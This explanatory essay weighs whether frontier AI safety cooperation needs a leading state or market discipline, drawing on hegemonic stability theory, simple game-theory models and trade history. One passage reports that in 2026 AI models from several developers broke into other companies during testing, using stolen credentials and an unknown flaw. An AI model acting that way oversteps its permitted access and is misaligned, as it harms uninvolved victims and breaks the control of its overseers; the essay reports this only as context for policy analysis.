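# Does frontier AI safety cooperation need a leading state, or can market incentives sustain it?

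## What is the disagreement about?

Frontier AI means the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time. A few companies, most of them in the United States and China, build these models, and an accident or misuse can harm people in countries that had no say in how the developer tested its product. Researchers, governments and some of the companies have therefore called for safety cooperation, meaning joint or matching action across jurisdictions on testing, security, incident reporting or limits on development. They disagree about what would make it last. Hegemonic stability theory, an old idea in international relations, holds that states cooperate only, or mainly, when one dominant state, called a hegemon or leading state, pays for the common rules and enforces them. The rival view is that private parties can enforce the rules through market discipline, in which buyers, insurers,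 lenders and investors charge more to a firm that breaks the rules or stop dealing with it.

### One developer waits, another does not

On 30 November 2026 Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models, said it would begin pretraining (the initial stage of training) for its next model in January instead of November. It wanted the time to improve its security and the model's alignment, meaning how far the model behaves as people intend. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, said no particular incident had prompted the delay, according to WPXI's *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns*. Smaller research runs continue, according to Business Today's *Anthropic delays next AI model training by six weeks*, and the company has held back the general release of some finished models until it can detect misuse better.

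About two weeks earlier, the Chinese company Alibaba had launched Qwen4-Max, which it says rivals the best American models. Bloomberg's *Alibaba unveils new flagship AI model in riposte to US rivals* describes it as part of a flurry of Chinese launches. Amodei puts the American lead over Chinese models at rarely more than six to twelve months, so six weeks is between about an eighth and a quarter of that lead. Alibaba added stronger security measures to the new model, but still released it.

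Anthropic's reasons for waiting involve people who are not its customers. An externality is a harm or benefit that falls on people who are not party to a transaction, and several occurred in 2026. In July OpenAI announced that its AI had broken into Hugging Face, another AI company, using stolen credentials and an unknown software flaw. Anthropic, Meta and Google later disclosed break-ins by their own models during testing, which KTVU's *Anthropic CEO announces delay in training company's latest AI model* lists by date. The victims had not agreed to take part in any test. Such harms also cross borders, and *The Global Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (Tallberg, Erman and colleagues, 2023) gives this as one reason national regulation falls short. It adds that a state with laxer rules may gain a competitive edge, and that other states may then loosen theirs.

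A lower risk of disaster is a public good. *Examining AI Safety as a Global Public Good* (Blomquist, Siegel and colleagues, 2025) sorts goods by whether a provider can exclude people from them and whether one person's use leaves less for others. A satellite network can exclude users but does not run down with use. Ocean fish stocks run down with use, but it is hard to exclude people from them. A stable climate is a public good because no one can be excluded from it and one person's benefit leaves no less for others. If Anthropic's six weeks stop a thief from stealing a dangerous model, people in Hangzhou are safer too, but Anthropic cannot charge them and bears the cost itself. The tools for lowering the risk may still be private, since computing power and specialist staff are scarce, and some safety techniques also make models more capable, which gives a state a reason to keep them secret.

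An example with invented numbers shows why this leads to trouble. Suppose there are two countries with one developer each. Delaying loses a country 10 points but gives both countries 6 points each in added safety. If both delay, each ends up with 2 points (6 + 6 − 10). If only one delays, it ends up with −4 and the other gets 6. The other is free riding, meaning that it enjoys a benefit while leaving the burden of providing it to others. If neither delays, both get 0. Whatever the other does, each country is 4 points better off if it doesn't delay. So neither delays and both get 0, although both would have preferred 2.

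Both accounts of enforcement are ways to change these numbers. Any penalty above 4 for carrying on makes delay the better choice, whether a powerful government or customers impose it. Even without penalties, a country that stood to gain 11 from its own delay, because it had more to lose from a disaster, would delay alone and tolerate the free rider. Blomquist and colleagues use the economist Mancur Olson's term "privileged group" for such actors, and warn that great powers which act separately may still speed up the race between them.

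Anthropic's closest competitors are other American companies, and an American law could bind all of them without any foreign government's consent. Chinese developers do not automatically gain what Anthropic gives up, because they learn from American models. ChinaTalk's *If US AI slows down, what happens to Chinese AI?* compares them to cyclists who ride in the leader's slipstream. It cites the research group Epoch, which estimates that Chinese models trail by about seven months, and the think tank IFP, which estimates that the gap in computing power alone should produce a lead of about thirteen. On IFP's figures, distillation (training one model on another's outputs) makes up about half of that thirteen-month lead. If American companies held back releases for six months, their followers would lose roughly six months of fresh models to copy, and the gap might hardly change. Limits on training,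 by contrast, would shrink the American lead. The evidence on distillation is scarce, so these figures are rough.

If they are even roughly right, only a long delay needs a foreign partner. Eli Lifland of the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, argues that making the risk very small would take many years of slowdown, far more than the American lead allows, so he thinks international coordination is likely necessary (Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, a reply to Amodei's essay). How much cooperation is needed depends largely on how much time safety work needs, and nobody has settled that.

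### Four things that "cooperation" can mean

*In Which Areas of Technical AI Safety Could Geopolitical Rivals Cooperate?* (Bucknall, Siddiqui et al., 2025) distinguishes coordination, where parties pursue a shared aim in parallel, from collaboration, where they do the work together. Its example of coordination is a ministerial statement that 27 countries and the EU signed in Seoul, and its example of collaboration is joint testing by the American and British AI safety institutes. This distinction concerns how closely the parties work. Cooperation can also be divided into four levels by how much each party gives up.

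**Shared testing methods** are the least demanding form of cooperation. Once developers measure a danger in the same way, a developer that departs from the method gains little and can no longer compare its results with the others'. Bucknall and colleagues consider research on common protocols and on verification promising areas for cooperation, even between rivals. Verification means checking, by means the other side accepts, that a party keeps an agreement. Running the tests together is harder because a joint test of whether a model can help to build a biological or nuclear weapon may expose state secrets, and a hostile partner could plant a backdoor in shared infrastructure.

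**Incident warnings** are harder to share, because the party that knows about an incident is usually the one it would embarrass. Google's model broke into three companies in May 2026, and Google disclosed it in September, after an inquiry from the *Wall Street Journal*. The White House has taken steps towards an incident hotline with China, and Amodei (2026) welcomes these steps in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*.

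**Common minimum standards**, such as compulsory testing before release, burden every developer each time it builds a model, and a developer that skips the test sells sooner. Developers can also act in similar ways without sharing a standard. Moonshot, a Chinese developer, deliberately limited its upgraded Kimi model's ability to carry out cyberattacks, according to China Daily's *Moonshot AI launches upgraded Kimi model* (2026). The report does not link this choice to any promise made abroad, so Moonshot could presumably reverse it without breaking one.

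**Agreed limits on development** are the hardest kind of cooperation. AI Impacts (2016) classed protection against a dangerous superintelligent system as a "mutual restraint" good, which exists only as long as countries refrain from building one. A single defector can destroy it, and each country that fears a defector has reason to build one first. A report summarised by Fudan University similarly argues that a pause by one laboratory would accomplish much less than a verified pause that laboratories in several countries begin together. *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (2025) cites Boudreaux's argument that the nuclear non-proliferation treaty became possible only once the superpowers were vulnerable to each other, and that AI has no similar basis yet. Limits must also survive elections, since one administration may negotiate a standard that the next abandons (*The AI Risk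 Spectrum*, 2025).

This order usually holds, but there are exceptions. In November 2024 the American and Chinese presidents agreed to keep the decision to use nuclear weapons under human control. That limit was probably easy to accept, since neither side much wanted to hand the decision to a machine. The levels still matter, because an arrangement that sustains shared testing for decades may fail the first time it has to stop a profitable training run.

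### Who writes the rule, and who enforces it

In the standard definition, from Krasner's *Structural causes and regime consequences* (1982; online 2009), a regime consists of the principles, norms, rules and decision-making procedures around which actors' expectations converge on an issue. A regime can exist without a treaty. Anthropic's delay is not a regime, because Alibaba has no reason to plan around it. The two companies would have a regime if each came to expect the other to wait under stated conditions and acted on that expectation.

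Regimes need someone to write the rules and someone to penalize violations, and these are often different people. Anthropic wrote, and itself enforces, a rule that it must wait 14 days before using a newly trained frontier model to help build more capable ones. Amodei proposes legislation that would require a wait of 60 to 90 days and give regulators the power to stop training. He has a reason to want outside enforcement, because without it, according to *The AI Risk Spectrum*, a company cannot credibly promise to keep up its standards.

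Tech Trenches' critical blog post *Same Song, New Ticker* objects that nobody outside Anthropic can check the delay, because nobody outside the company saw the original November date. The post still accepts that something moved, because Anthropic had mentioned a delay in the prospectus for its stock-market listing, where a false statement carries legal risk. Investors can therefore rely on the company's word partly because a state punishes lies to investors.

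One body can write a rule and another enforce it. A private body may write a testing standard that a government then makes compulsory, or a legislature may pass a rule that insurers enforce more strictly than the police do. *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (2025) argues that private governance bodies work across borders more readily than governments. That may well be true of drafting and auditing, but it leaves open what a developer loses when it fails the audit.

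The table sorts arrangements by the enforcer. All the examples are hypothetical.

| Arrangement | Who enforces | What a rule-breaker loses | Example for frontier AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leading state with non-market leverage | One powerful government | Aid, protection or vital supplies; it may face sanctions | A government withholds advanced chips from countries whose developers skip safety tests |
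| State or bloc with market-access leverage | The government of a large market | The right to sell there | A bloc bars models that lack a safety certificate |
| Small leading group | A few states that gain by acting together even if all others contribute nothing | The other members' restraint, and whatever they jointly withhold | The United States and China hold their developers to matching limits |
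| Market discipline alone | Buyers, insurers, lenders and investors, by their own choice | Customers, insurance cover or cheap capital | Insurers refuse to cover firms that deploy an untested model |

The boundary between market access and market discipline causes the most confusion. *Some Simple Economics of AGI* (2026) proposes that democracies make access to their markets conditional on verifiable safety standards, and describes this as using their collective purchasing power. But the proposal is a border measure against uncertified AI services, which stops even customers who want those services from buying them. A government that closes its market is using state power, so evidence that this works is not evidence that market discipline works.

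Leverage can also damage the cooperation it is meant to support. *Advancing a Global Framework for AI Safety and Governance* (2026) criticises export controls and technological blockades for putting national interests above common ones. Amodei wants the United States to seek coordination with China on safety without relaxing export controls.

### Where the developers are

The leading American developers are Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and Meta, and the leading Chinese ones include Alibaba, Moonshot, DeepSeek, Tencent and Zhipu. In late November 2026 the best public American model, Claude Fable 5.2, scored 65 on an index by the firm Artificial Analysis, and the best Chinese one, Kimi K3.1 Pro, scored 47, according to Tom's Hardware's *Beijing's AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind*. Segal's *The AI Balance of Power* puts the United States' share of the world's AI chip cluster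 performance at about 75 percent in May 2025 and China's at 15 percent. Most of the American money is private. Private investment in AI was more than $109 billion in 2024, while federal spending on non-defence AI research was roughly $3.3 billion in fiscal 2025. Many Chinese models are open-weight, so anyone with suitable hardware can download and run them, and no buyer or government can easily take them back afterwards. Qwen4-Max is not open-weight, though Alibaba has promised smaller versions of the series.

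### What would count as evidence

Hegemonic stability theory predicts that cooperation will begin once one state takes on the burden of leading, and weaken when that state loses the power or the will to continue. A regime that several moderately powerful states founded without a leader, or one that kept working long after its leader withdrew, would count against the theory. A powerful state that could lead but doesn't is weaker evidence either way, because the theory implies that cooperation needs a leader but need not imply that a powerful state will become one.

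Market discipline would be at work if a developer broke a safety rule, lost customers or had to pay more for insurance and capital, and then changed its conduct, and if developers in other countries took note. The evidence would be strongest where no government requires the rule. The case for market discipline would be weaker if breaches brought no commercial loss, or if the private penalty disappeared once a law behind it lapsed. Share prices can be misleading evidence. Anthropic's shares rose 15.9 percent on the day it announced the delay, but this may not have been a reward for caution. According to the Tech Trenches post, the index provider MSCI was adding the stock to its global indexes at that day's close, which forced index funds to buy.

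The intermediate arrangements need separate tests. Market-access leverage works if foreign developers adopt the rule in order to keep selling, and fails if they leave the market or build a separate version for it. Its effect is larger if they also follow the rule elsewhere. An arrangement counts as leadership by a small group only if the members kept contributing when outsiders did not, and no member would have supplied the whole effort alone. If one member contributes nearly everything, the arrangement depends on a leading state.

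A success is evidence only about the level of cooperation at which it happened, and conduct alone does not show what caused it. Zhipu, like Anthropic, has reportedly delayed releases, but Tom's Hardware, citing Reuters, attributes Zhipu's delays to reduced access to advanced chips. If that is right, they are not evidence about safety cooperation. Moonshot's limit on cyberattacks is more ambiguous, because foreign customers, Chinese regulators or the company's own caution could each explain it. Choosing between these explanations requires knowing who would have penalised Moonshot for leaving the limit out.

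## Why would cooperation need a leading state?

Hegemonic stability theory began in economic history as an explanation of the Great Depression. In *The World in Depression* (1973), the American economist Charles Kindleberger argued that the slump of the 1930s was so severe partly because no country had taken charge of the world economy. Britain, which had managed it in the nineteenth century, was no longer strong enough, and the United States, though able to take over, would not. Kindleberger concluded that "there has to be a stabilizer, one stabilizer" (quoted in Webb and Krasner, *Hegemonic stability theory*, 1989).

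Kindleberger treated a stable world economy as a public good, since every country benefits from it whether or not it contributes. A small country knows that its help would hardly change the result, so it looks after itself and hopes that others will maintain stability. If all countries are small or medium-sized, they all reason this way and too little gets done. A very large country can change the result on its own, and it receives much of the benefit.

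Webb and Krasner say the leading state must organise tariff cuts and keep its own market open in a recession, when foreign producers most need customers. It must also supply the currency in which others trade, manage exchange rates, lend in a crisis when nobody else will, and provide capital for poorer countries. Several of these services burden the leader most when it would rather look after itself. For example, an open market in a recession lets imports take sales from manufacturers already in trouble. Kindleberger cared less about how an open economy comes into being than about who keeps it from collapsing, so a crisis tests his claim better than an ordinary year.

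The political scientist Stephen Krasner reached a similar conclusion by a different route. Krasner (1976), in *State Power and the Structure of International Trade*, asked what open trade does for four things that governments want: national income, economic growth, social stability and political power. A small state gains a lot of income from trade and has little power to lose. A large, advanced state trades only a small part of what it produces, so it could do without trade more easily than its partners could, and this gives it a threat to use against them. Krasner then worked out what different sets of states would produce:

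- Many small, highly developed states would probably trade openly, since all of them gain and none can hold the others to ransom.
- A few very large states at unequal levels of development would probably stay closed. The less developed ones fear dependence, and the advanced ones cannot force them to open.
- One state much larger and more advanced than the rest would probably produce open trade, above all while its lead was growing.

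Krasner did not claim that a leading state is the only way to get open trade. Of the combinations he considered, he thought openness was least likely among a few very large, unequal states, roughly the position of the United States and China in AI. But his reasoning is about trade, and a state may want a rival's AI model to be safe even when it doesn't want the rival's goods.

Robert Gilpin, in *U.S. Power and the Multinational Corporation* (1975), put more weight on force. He described a rich core that sets and enforces the economic rules for a poorer periphery. The periphery accepts them partly because the core is powerful and partly because both grow. Gilpin and Krasner also dropped Kindleberger's assumption that all states want the same result. A state may refuse a deal that would make it richer because a dangerous rival would gain even more. International relations scholars call this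 a concern with relative gains, and it makes agreement harder than it would be in an ordinary public-goods problem.

Hegemonic stability theory had no name until Robert Keohane, who became its best-known critic, coined the term in 1980 (Cohen, 2008, *International Political Economy*). *The demand for international regimes* (Keohane, 1982) defines it as the view that concentrated power in one dominant state helps strong regimes to develop. Cohen recalls that Keohane described the postwar United States as "Gulliver among the Lilliputians". American scholars had a practical reason to care about the theory because, by the 1970s, their country's power seemed to be declining. Kindleberger, Gilpin and Krasner all expected the open economy to weaken as a result, a forecast that later researchers could test.

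### Who pays, and who is made to pay

In *The limits of hegemonic stability theory*, Snidal (1985) pointed out that writers were using "hegemonic stability" as the name for two theories. In the benevolent version, the leader provides the common good by itself and others enjoy it, while in the coercive version the leader makes the others contribute.

Suppose a common rule is worth B to all states together and costs C to supply. A state that receives a share s of the benefit gains sB. It will pay the entire cost by itself if

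sB > C.

This is the condition for Olson's privileged group. Suppose the total benefit B is 100 and the cost C is 30. A state with a 40 percent share gains 40, pays 30 and is 10 better off, so it pays alone. The other states pay nothing and share the remaining 60. In this benevolent version of the theory, weak states do very well, and Snidal thinks much of the theory's appeal comes from such attractive implications about who gets what.

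The same leader could instead threaten to close its market or withdraw military protection unless the others pay 20 of the 30. It would then be 30 better off, minus the cost of making the threats, and the others would be 40 better off. They would prefer the benevolent leader, but they would still rather have the rule than no rule. Coercion also increases the number of states that might lead. A state with a 25 percent share loses 5 if it pays for everything. If it can collect 20 from the others, it pays only 10 for a benefit of 25, so it has a reason to lead as long as enforcement costs it less than 15. But the same power would let it collect 80 from the others, who gain only 75 from the rule and would then be better off without it.

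Leading states have used both concessions and coercion to get other countries to cooperate. According to Krasner, the United States preferred free trade after 1945 but tolerated the European Common Market and Japanese import restrictions to keep these countries in its sphere of influence. In the same years, it used its economic leverage over Britain to force an end to the system of trade preferences within the British Empire.

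The two versions also call for different kinds of power. A state needs wealth and a large stake in the result to pay for cooperation, but to coerce others it needs something they cannot easily replace, such as a big market, a military guarantee or control over a vital supply. A rich country that fears an AI disaster might have a large stake but no means of coercing others.

The formula assumes that one state can supply the good by paying enough, which limits its use for frontier AI. The assumption may hold for shared testing methods, which a single government could develop and give away, but not for a limit on development that any single defector can ruin. However large a state's share of the benefit, it is not worthwhile to pay for restraint that another country will undo. The benevolent version therefore has little to offer for this kind of good, and the leader would have to coerce the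 other country or reach an agreement with it.

### When two states can do the work of one

Suppose instead that no state has a 40 percent share. The two largest states receive 25 percent each, and many small states share the rest. Neither large state will pay 30 to gain 25. But if they split the cost, each pays 15 and gains 25, a net gain of 10, even if every small state free-rides. The literature calls a small leading group like this a k-group. Snidal objected that hegemonic stability theory simply assumes such groups cannot act together.

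As power spreads out, the group has to grow. If the largest states receive only 10 percent each, three of them would just break even, since together they would receive 30 and contribute 30. Four would receive 40 together, so each would contribute 7.5 and receive 10. A group of four is harder to hold together than a pair because it has more members to watch and each has a net gain of only 2.5.

Whether the two states can trust each other to contribute depends on how much a half-funded project is worth. Suppose it is worth nothing, as with a single inspection agency that cannot open on half its budget. Each state then knows that the project will fail without its contribution of 15, so it gains nothing by holding back when the other has paid. The only danger is that each waits for the other to pay first.

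More often, half the effort yields about half the benefit. Each payment of 15 then produces a total benefit of 50, and each of the two states receives 12.5 of it. The table shows what one state gains or loses.

| | The other state pays | The other state does not pay |
|---|---|---|
| It pays | 10 | −2.5 |
| It does not pay | 12.5 | 0 |

A state is 2.5 better off if it doesn't pay, whatever the other state does. The two countries deciding whether to delay a model faced the same problem, which game theorists call the Prisoners' Dilemma. Keohane's *After Hegemony* traces the name to a story of two partners in crime who both confess, although both would serve less time if they stayed silent.

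The result can change when the same two states face the choice repeatedly. Stone (2008) observes that most theories of international public goods describe a single choice, while theories built on repeated games do not explicitly describe cooperation as supplying a public good. The example can be extended to include both repeated choices and a public good.

Suppose that the two states face the choice every round, and that each will pay as long as it believes the other is paying. If one discovers that the other has cheated, it stops paying for good. Each state values a point in the next round at d points now, where d is a number between 0 and 1 called the discount factor. A patient state has a d close to 1. If both cooperate for ever, each receives 10 a round, and the whole stream is worth

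10 / (1 − d).

A cheat receives 12.5 a round until the other notices. If that takes T rounds, the cheat's stream is worth

12.5 × (1 − d^T) / (1 − d),

and nothing after that. Cooperation is at least as good as cheating when 10 is no less than 12.5 × (1 − d^T), which simplifies to

d^T ≥ 0.2.

The required patience rises quickly with the delay.

| Rounds before the other state notices (T) | Smallest d at which cooperation holds |
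|---|---|
| 1 | 0.20 |
| 2 | 0.45 |
| 4 | 0.67 |
| 8 | 0.82 |

Even a government that cares very little about the future will keep the agreement if the other state would notice cheating after one round, but only a patient government will keep it if cheating would stay hidden for eight. Better verification can therefore do some of what a powerful enforcer would do, because it shortens the time to detection, T, without making anyone stronger.

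The discount factor reflects impatience, but it also falls when a government doubts that there will be a next round. Suppose a government cares about the future as much as the present, but thinks there is a one-in-three chance each round that the contest will be decided for good. Its d is then two-thirds. Cooperation holds if detection takes three rounds (d^T is about 0.30), but narrowly fails if it takes four (d^T is just under 0.20). Governments that believe one of them will soon win the AI race for good would therefore need very quick detection, or much larger gains from cooperating than in this example.

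The calculation assumes that the injured state never resumes payments, which is the heaviest penalty it can impose by withdrawing. This favors cooperation, because a state that expects forgiveness has less to fear from breaking the agreement. But it also means that a false alarm would end an agreement that both states had kept.

A leading state avoids part of this problem if it gains enough to pay for everything alone, because it then doesn't need to know what the others are doing. A coercive leader still has to detect violations before it can punish them.

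### How well does the theory fit the past?

Krasner was one of the first to test the theory against a long stretch of history. He checked whether trade opened when a leading country was rising and closed when it was falling. He measured openness by tariffs, the ratio of trade to national income, and how much rich countries traded inside their own regional blocs. He measured power by comparing the leading country's income per head, economic size, and shares of world trade and foreign investment with those of its nearest rival.

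| Period | Power | Trade | Does the theory fit? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1820–1879 | Britain rising | Opening | Yes |
| 1880–1900 | Britain starting to decline | Closing slightly | Yes |
| 1900–1913 | Britain declining further | Opening, though tariffs hardly changed | No |
| 1919–1939 | United States the strongest economy | Closing sharply | No |
| 1945–1960 | United States dominant | Opening | Yes |
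| 1960 to the early 1970s | United States declining | Still opening | No |

Krasner acknowledges that three of the six periods do not fit the theory well. *Problematic Lucidity*, a later article in the same journal, makes this its main criticism. The article also credits Krasner's clear statement of the puzzle with setting the agenda for years of research, which helps explain why the theory has had more influence than its fit with the evidence would suggest.

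Krasner noticed that in the cases that didn't fit his theory, trade policy changed late. Britain stayed open long after its lead began to shrink, and the United States opened up long after it had taken the lead. He explained the delay by trade policy's effect on domestic politics. When Britain abolished the Corn Laws, its tariffs on imported grain, in 1846, the change strengthened exporters and the bankers of the City of London and weakened the farmers who might later have demanded protection. By the time Britain's interests had changed, the people who would have pressed for a new policy had lost most of their influence. Krasner thought that it usually takes an outside shock, such as a war or a depression, to make a country abandon such a policy.

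The explanation is plausible, but it makes the theory harder to refute. If policy can trail power by decades, an open economy under a weak leader is no longer evidence against the theory unless someone says how long the delay should be. Webb and Krasner concede that nobody had yet systematically analyzed these delays.

Other historians doubt that Britain acted as the theory says a leader does, even at its height. McKeown (1983), in *Hegemonic stability theory and 19th century tariff levels in Europe*, accepts that Britain was dominant but finds its behaviour generally inconsistent with the theory. He also objects that the theory's supporters never explained how a leader creates and maintains a regime. He proposes that a "political business cycle" explains the changes in tariffs instead. If he is right, tariffs across Europe could have moved together without Britain directing them. Lacher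 and Germann (2012), in *Before Hegemony*, list several later writers who similarly argued that the theory fails to show how British wealth turned into an open international order.

Nye, in *Political Economy of Anglo-French Trade, 1689-1899*, goes further and disputes that Britain was a free trader for most of the century. He writes that even after the repeal of the Corn Laws, British tariffs remained higher than French ones until the last few decades of the century. This does not quite contradict Krasner, who was measuring whether trade was becoming more open, since British tariffs did fall from the 1820s on. But Britain's higher tariffs weaken the claim that it led by example.

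The best evidence for British leadership is the Cobden-Chevalier treaty of 1860, in which Britain and France removed most of the trade barriers between them. Similar treaties followed across Europe. According to Krasner, the French emperor cared more about good relations with Britain than about the economic effects. If so, British power did help to open trade, but more through diplomacy and military weight than through economic reward. But the United States, whose economy was already larger than Britain's by 1860, kept its high tariffs throughout, and Britain could not make it lower them.

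Keohane's 1980 essay compared international rules on oil, trade and money between 1967 and 1977, when American power was supposed to be declining. A general decline cannot by itself explain why the rules fared differently, because the country and the decade are the same in all three cases. Webb and Krasner later assembled evidence showing how much the three cases differed.

Oil fits the argument well. Arab exporters tried to impose an embargo after the 1967 Middle East war and failed, but they succeeded in 1973. In between, the United States had become a net importer of crude oil and had lost the spare production it could have used to make up the shortfall.

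**Money** is harder to classify. The system of fixed exchange rates, which the United States had largely designed, ended in the early 1970s. But the United States itself chose to begin the change in August 1971. It still had the power to overturn the rules, so its weakness cannot fully explain why the system ended.

Trade is a poor fit for the idea that cooperation needs a leading state. In the late 1970s governments agreed on another round of tariff cuts. The growth of world trade relative to world output fell only slightly, from 1.45 times as fast in the 1960s to 1.40 times in the 1970s and 1.38 times from 1980 to 1987. Governments did turn to other barriers, such as quotas, and the share of American manufactured imports subject to them rose from 6 to 13 percent between 1980 and 1983. Webb and Krasner could not find data showing whether these barriers restricted trade more than the old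 tariffs had.

The comparison suggests that a state can be dominant in one field and ordinary in another. *Oil and Order* (2021) calls this partial hegemony. It applies the term to the American position in oil and suggests that a similar shift may be under way in other fields, possibly including technological innovation and cyber security. A country's ability to lead on AI therefore depends on its control over the things AI developers need, and its total output or number of warships is a poor guide to that ability.

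### Can the rules outlast their maker?

Keohane accepts that the United States built most of the postwar economic regimes, and that hegemony often plays an important part in creating regimes. But he argues that a regime is easier to maintain than to create, so it can survive its founder's decline.

He begins by distinguishing cooperation from harmony. If two governments would do what suits each other anyway, they are in harmony and don't need to cooperate. They cooperate when their policies conflict, or might conflict, and they adjust them. A regime makes the adjustment easier by giving governments regular meetings, agreed procedures and information about who is keeping the rules. If they let the regime lapse, they would have to build all of this again. In the example with two states, a working regime shortens T and may reduce C as well. Two states that could never have justified setting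 up a regime may therefore find it worthwhile to keep one they have inherited.

Keohane deliberately adopted his opponents' assumption that governments are selfish and calculating. He wanted to show that it did not justify their pessimism about cooperation. He also admitted that agreements between unequal states are often less voluntary than they look. A powerful state can limit the others' choices before bargaining starts, and a weak state may then sign because refusing would be worse.

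John Ikenberry, another American political scientist, gives a further reason why a leading state might build rules that outlast its dominance. Weaker states fear that a newly dominant state will exploit or abandon them. If it ties itself to institutions that limit what it can do, they have less reason to resist, and it needs to do less to enforce the rules. Over time, governments and firms arrange their affairs around these institutions, which become harder to replace. Ikenberry agrees that setting up such an order takes great power, but he argues that power is not enough, because the leading states that built lasting institutions were democracies, and earlier, undemocratic ones did not build them when they had the chance.

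Snidal made a more radical objection, arguing that both versions of the theory apply only if the issue involves a public good and states cannot act collectively. If either condition is missing, the leader's decline may do no harm and may even improve the result. In the example with a 40 percent state, the other states can safely rely on the leader to provide the good. Once they no longer can, the next-largest states have a reason to contribute and a claim to a say in the rules. Hovi and Rasch (1986), in *Hegemonic Decline and the Possibility of International Cooperation*, agree that declining hegemony need not end cooperation, but they find Snidal's argument for this ill-founded and offer another model to support that conclusion.

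Bailin (2001) argues in *From Traditional to Institutionalized Hegemony* that a group of great powers replaced the United States as the hegemon in the mid-1970s because the main international financial institutions were too large and inflexible to deal with global crises. If she is right, the open economy of the late twentieth century is evidence for leadership by a small group of states, but not for leadership by a single state or for institutions that run themselves.

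Defenders of the theory have several replies, the simplest being that the United States never stopped leading. According to Webb and Krasner, the American share of the combined output of the rich countries in the OECD fell from 57.7 percent in 1953 to 40.4 percent in 1970, then stayed at about 40 percent until 1986. A slowly weakening leader would explain why the world economy became less stable in the 1970s without closing. This reply may well be correct, but it is convenient, because Kindleberger, Gilpin and Krasner had all declared American dominance over, or nearly over, by the mid-1970s, and their successors revised that judgement after the expected collapse did not happen. The reply would be more convincing if the theory's defenders had specified in advance how much decline ends a state's leadership.

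Another reply is that critics have been testing a claim the founders never made. Krasner allowed for open trade without a leader, and Kindleberger was mainly concerned with emergencies. When several poor countries could not repay their debts in the early 1980s, the United States, the earlier leader, kept its market open and provided emergency finance. The episode supports Kindleberger at least as well as it supports Keohane.

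The reply most relevant to AI concerns security. The countries that cooperated successfully after 1945 were nearly all military allies of the United States. They had little reason to worry if a partner gained more from a deal, because a richer ally made all of them safer. By contrast, Washington restricted trade that might help the Soviet economy or military, even though this cost American exporters business and annoyed European allies and Japan. Webb and Krasner conclude that much of postwar trade and investment depended on a security system that the United States had set up for its own purposes.

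The postwar economy is therefore a limited guide to frontier AI. It shows that rules can survive a decline in the leader's power when the members are allies, but not that rivals can maintain rules, let alone create them, without any leader. Keohane also argues that regimes are harder to create than to maintain, and AI does not yet have a strong one.

### Power without the will to use it

The United States between the world wars is the standard example of a state that could have led but did not. In 1928 its economy was more than three times as large as the next largest, the Soviet Union's, and its income per head was about one and a half times Britain's. Yet the United States raised tariffs in 1922 and again in 1930, when the Smoot-Hawley Act set off a wave of protectionism abroad. It refused to discuss its allies' war debts together with the German reparations from which they hoped to pay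 them. In 1933 President Roosevelt took the country off the gold standard shortly before an international conference meant to repair the monetary system, which undercut the conference.

It is unclear how much the United States could have done. Krasner notes that its share of world trade was only 26 percent larger than its nearest rival's, whereas Britain's share in the late nineteenth century had been about twice its nearest rival's. But the United States made so little effort that it never really tested the limits of its power.

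Kindleberger treats willingness to lead as a separate condition from strength, so the American refusal is part of his explanation of the Depression. Krasner predicts that a state in America's position will want open trade because it benefits from it, so the refusal counts against his argument and he has to explain it by domestic politics. Congressional committees, which any industry could lobby, set the tariffs and settled disputes between industries by raising protection for everyone.

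The earlier formula shows how this can happen. A country with a 40 percent share gains 40 from a rule that costs it 30, so it should pay for the rule. But suppose the entire cost falls on one industry, which receives only 5 of the benefit. That industry would lose 25 and will fight the rule, while the other 35 of the benefit is spread among people who may hardly notice it. The government could compensate the industry and still have 10 left over. If it cannot or will not, the country behaves as though the rule were not worth having. The same could happen with a safety rule whose cost falls on a few AI developers while the benefit goes to everyone else.

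A leading state can also lose the will to lead while it still has the power to. Keohane (1984), in *After Hegemony Cooperation is Still Possible*, argued that the United States had lost the ability to make and enforce the rules, and that its "egoism" would make it less willing to invest in leadership. *After Hegemony* adds that the Europeans had become less inclined to defer to American initiatives, and less convinced that they had to defer in return for American protection against the Soviet Union. A leading state needs partners who think it worth following, and it may lose some by treating them badly, even before its economy shrinks.

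If leadership requires both power and will, a powerful but unwilling state should have much the same effect as no leader. New, burdensome rules will not appear, though old ones may last for some time out of habit and because they are useful. The damage will be greatest in a crisis, when some state has to accept a loss on behalf of others. A powerful but unwilling state can also be worse than an absent one, because it can undermine what others attempt. Two states with 25 percent each can still share a cost of 30 if the 40 percent state contributes nothing, but they cannot maintain a limit on development if that state ignores it.

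This version of the theory is more realistic than one based on power alone, but it can become circular. If the only sign that a state lacks the will to lead is that cooperation failed, no failure can count against the theory. Researchers have to judge will by other evidence, such as what the state spends on the common good, whether it binds its own firms, and whether it keeps its commitments in bad times.

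By that standard American policy had changed by 1934, when the Reciprocal Trade Agreements Act moved much of the power over tariffs from Congress to the president. By 1945 the United States had made trade treaties with twenty-seven countries. The treaties covered 64 percent of its dutiable imports and cut the rates by an average of 44 percent, although the rates had been so high that the effect was modest. The country had not grown more dominant. Between 1928 and 1937 its lead in income per head, economic size and trade shrank, and only its lead in foreign investment grew.

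## How can a market enforce rules across borders?

Both versions of hegemonic stability theory make a government the enforcer. But a firm can also penalise another firm in a country where it has no authority. A marine insurer in London cannot arrest a shipowner in Piraeus, but it can refuse to insure the ship. If cargo owners won't use an uninsured ship, the owner has to repair it or leave it idle. Four things must be true for this to work:

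1. Firms know the rule, and it is clear enough for others to recognise a breach.
2. Someone outside the firm can see whether it complies.
3. A counterparty (a buyer, insurer, lender or investor) would itself lose from a breach, so it raises its price or refuses to deal.
4. The firm loses more business than it saves by breaking the rule.

Suppose a firm saves k by breaking a rule and would lose L if all its counterparties left. A share q of that business would leave on learning of the breach, and the chance that they learn of it is p. A firm that cares only about profit will comply if

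p × q × L > k.

In the earlier example of two countries deciding whether to delay a model, each was 4 points better off if it carried on, so k is 4. Suppose L is 20. If half the business would leave and the chance of discovery is 80 percent, the expected loss is 8 and the firm complies. If the chance of discovery falls to 30 percent, the expected loss is 3 and the firm breaks the rule. It also breaks the rule if the chance stays at 80 percent but only a fifth of the business would leave, since the expected loss is then 3.2.

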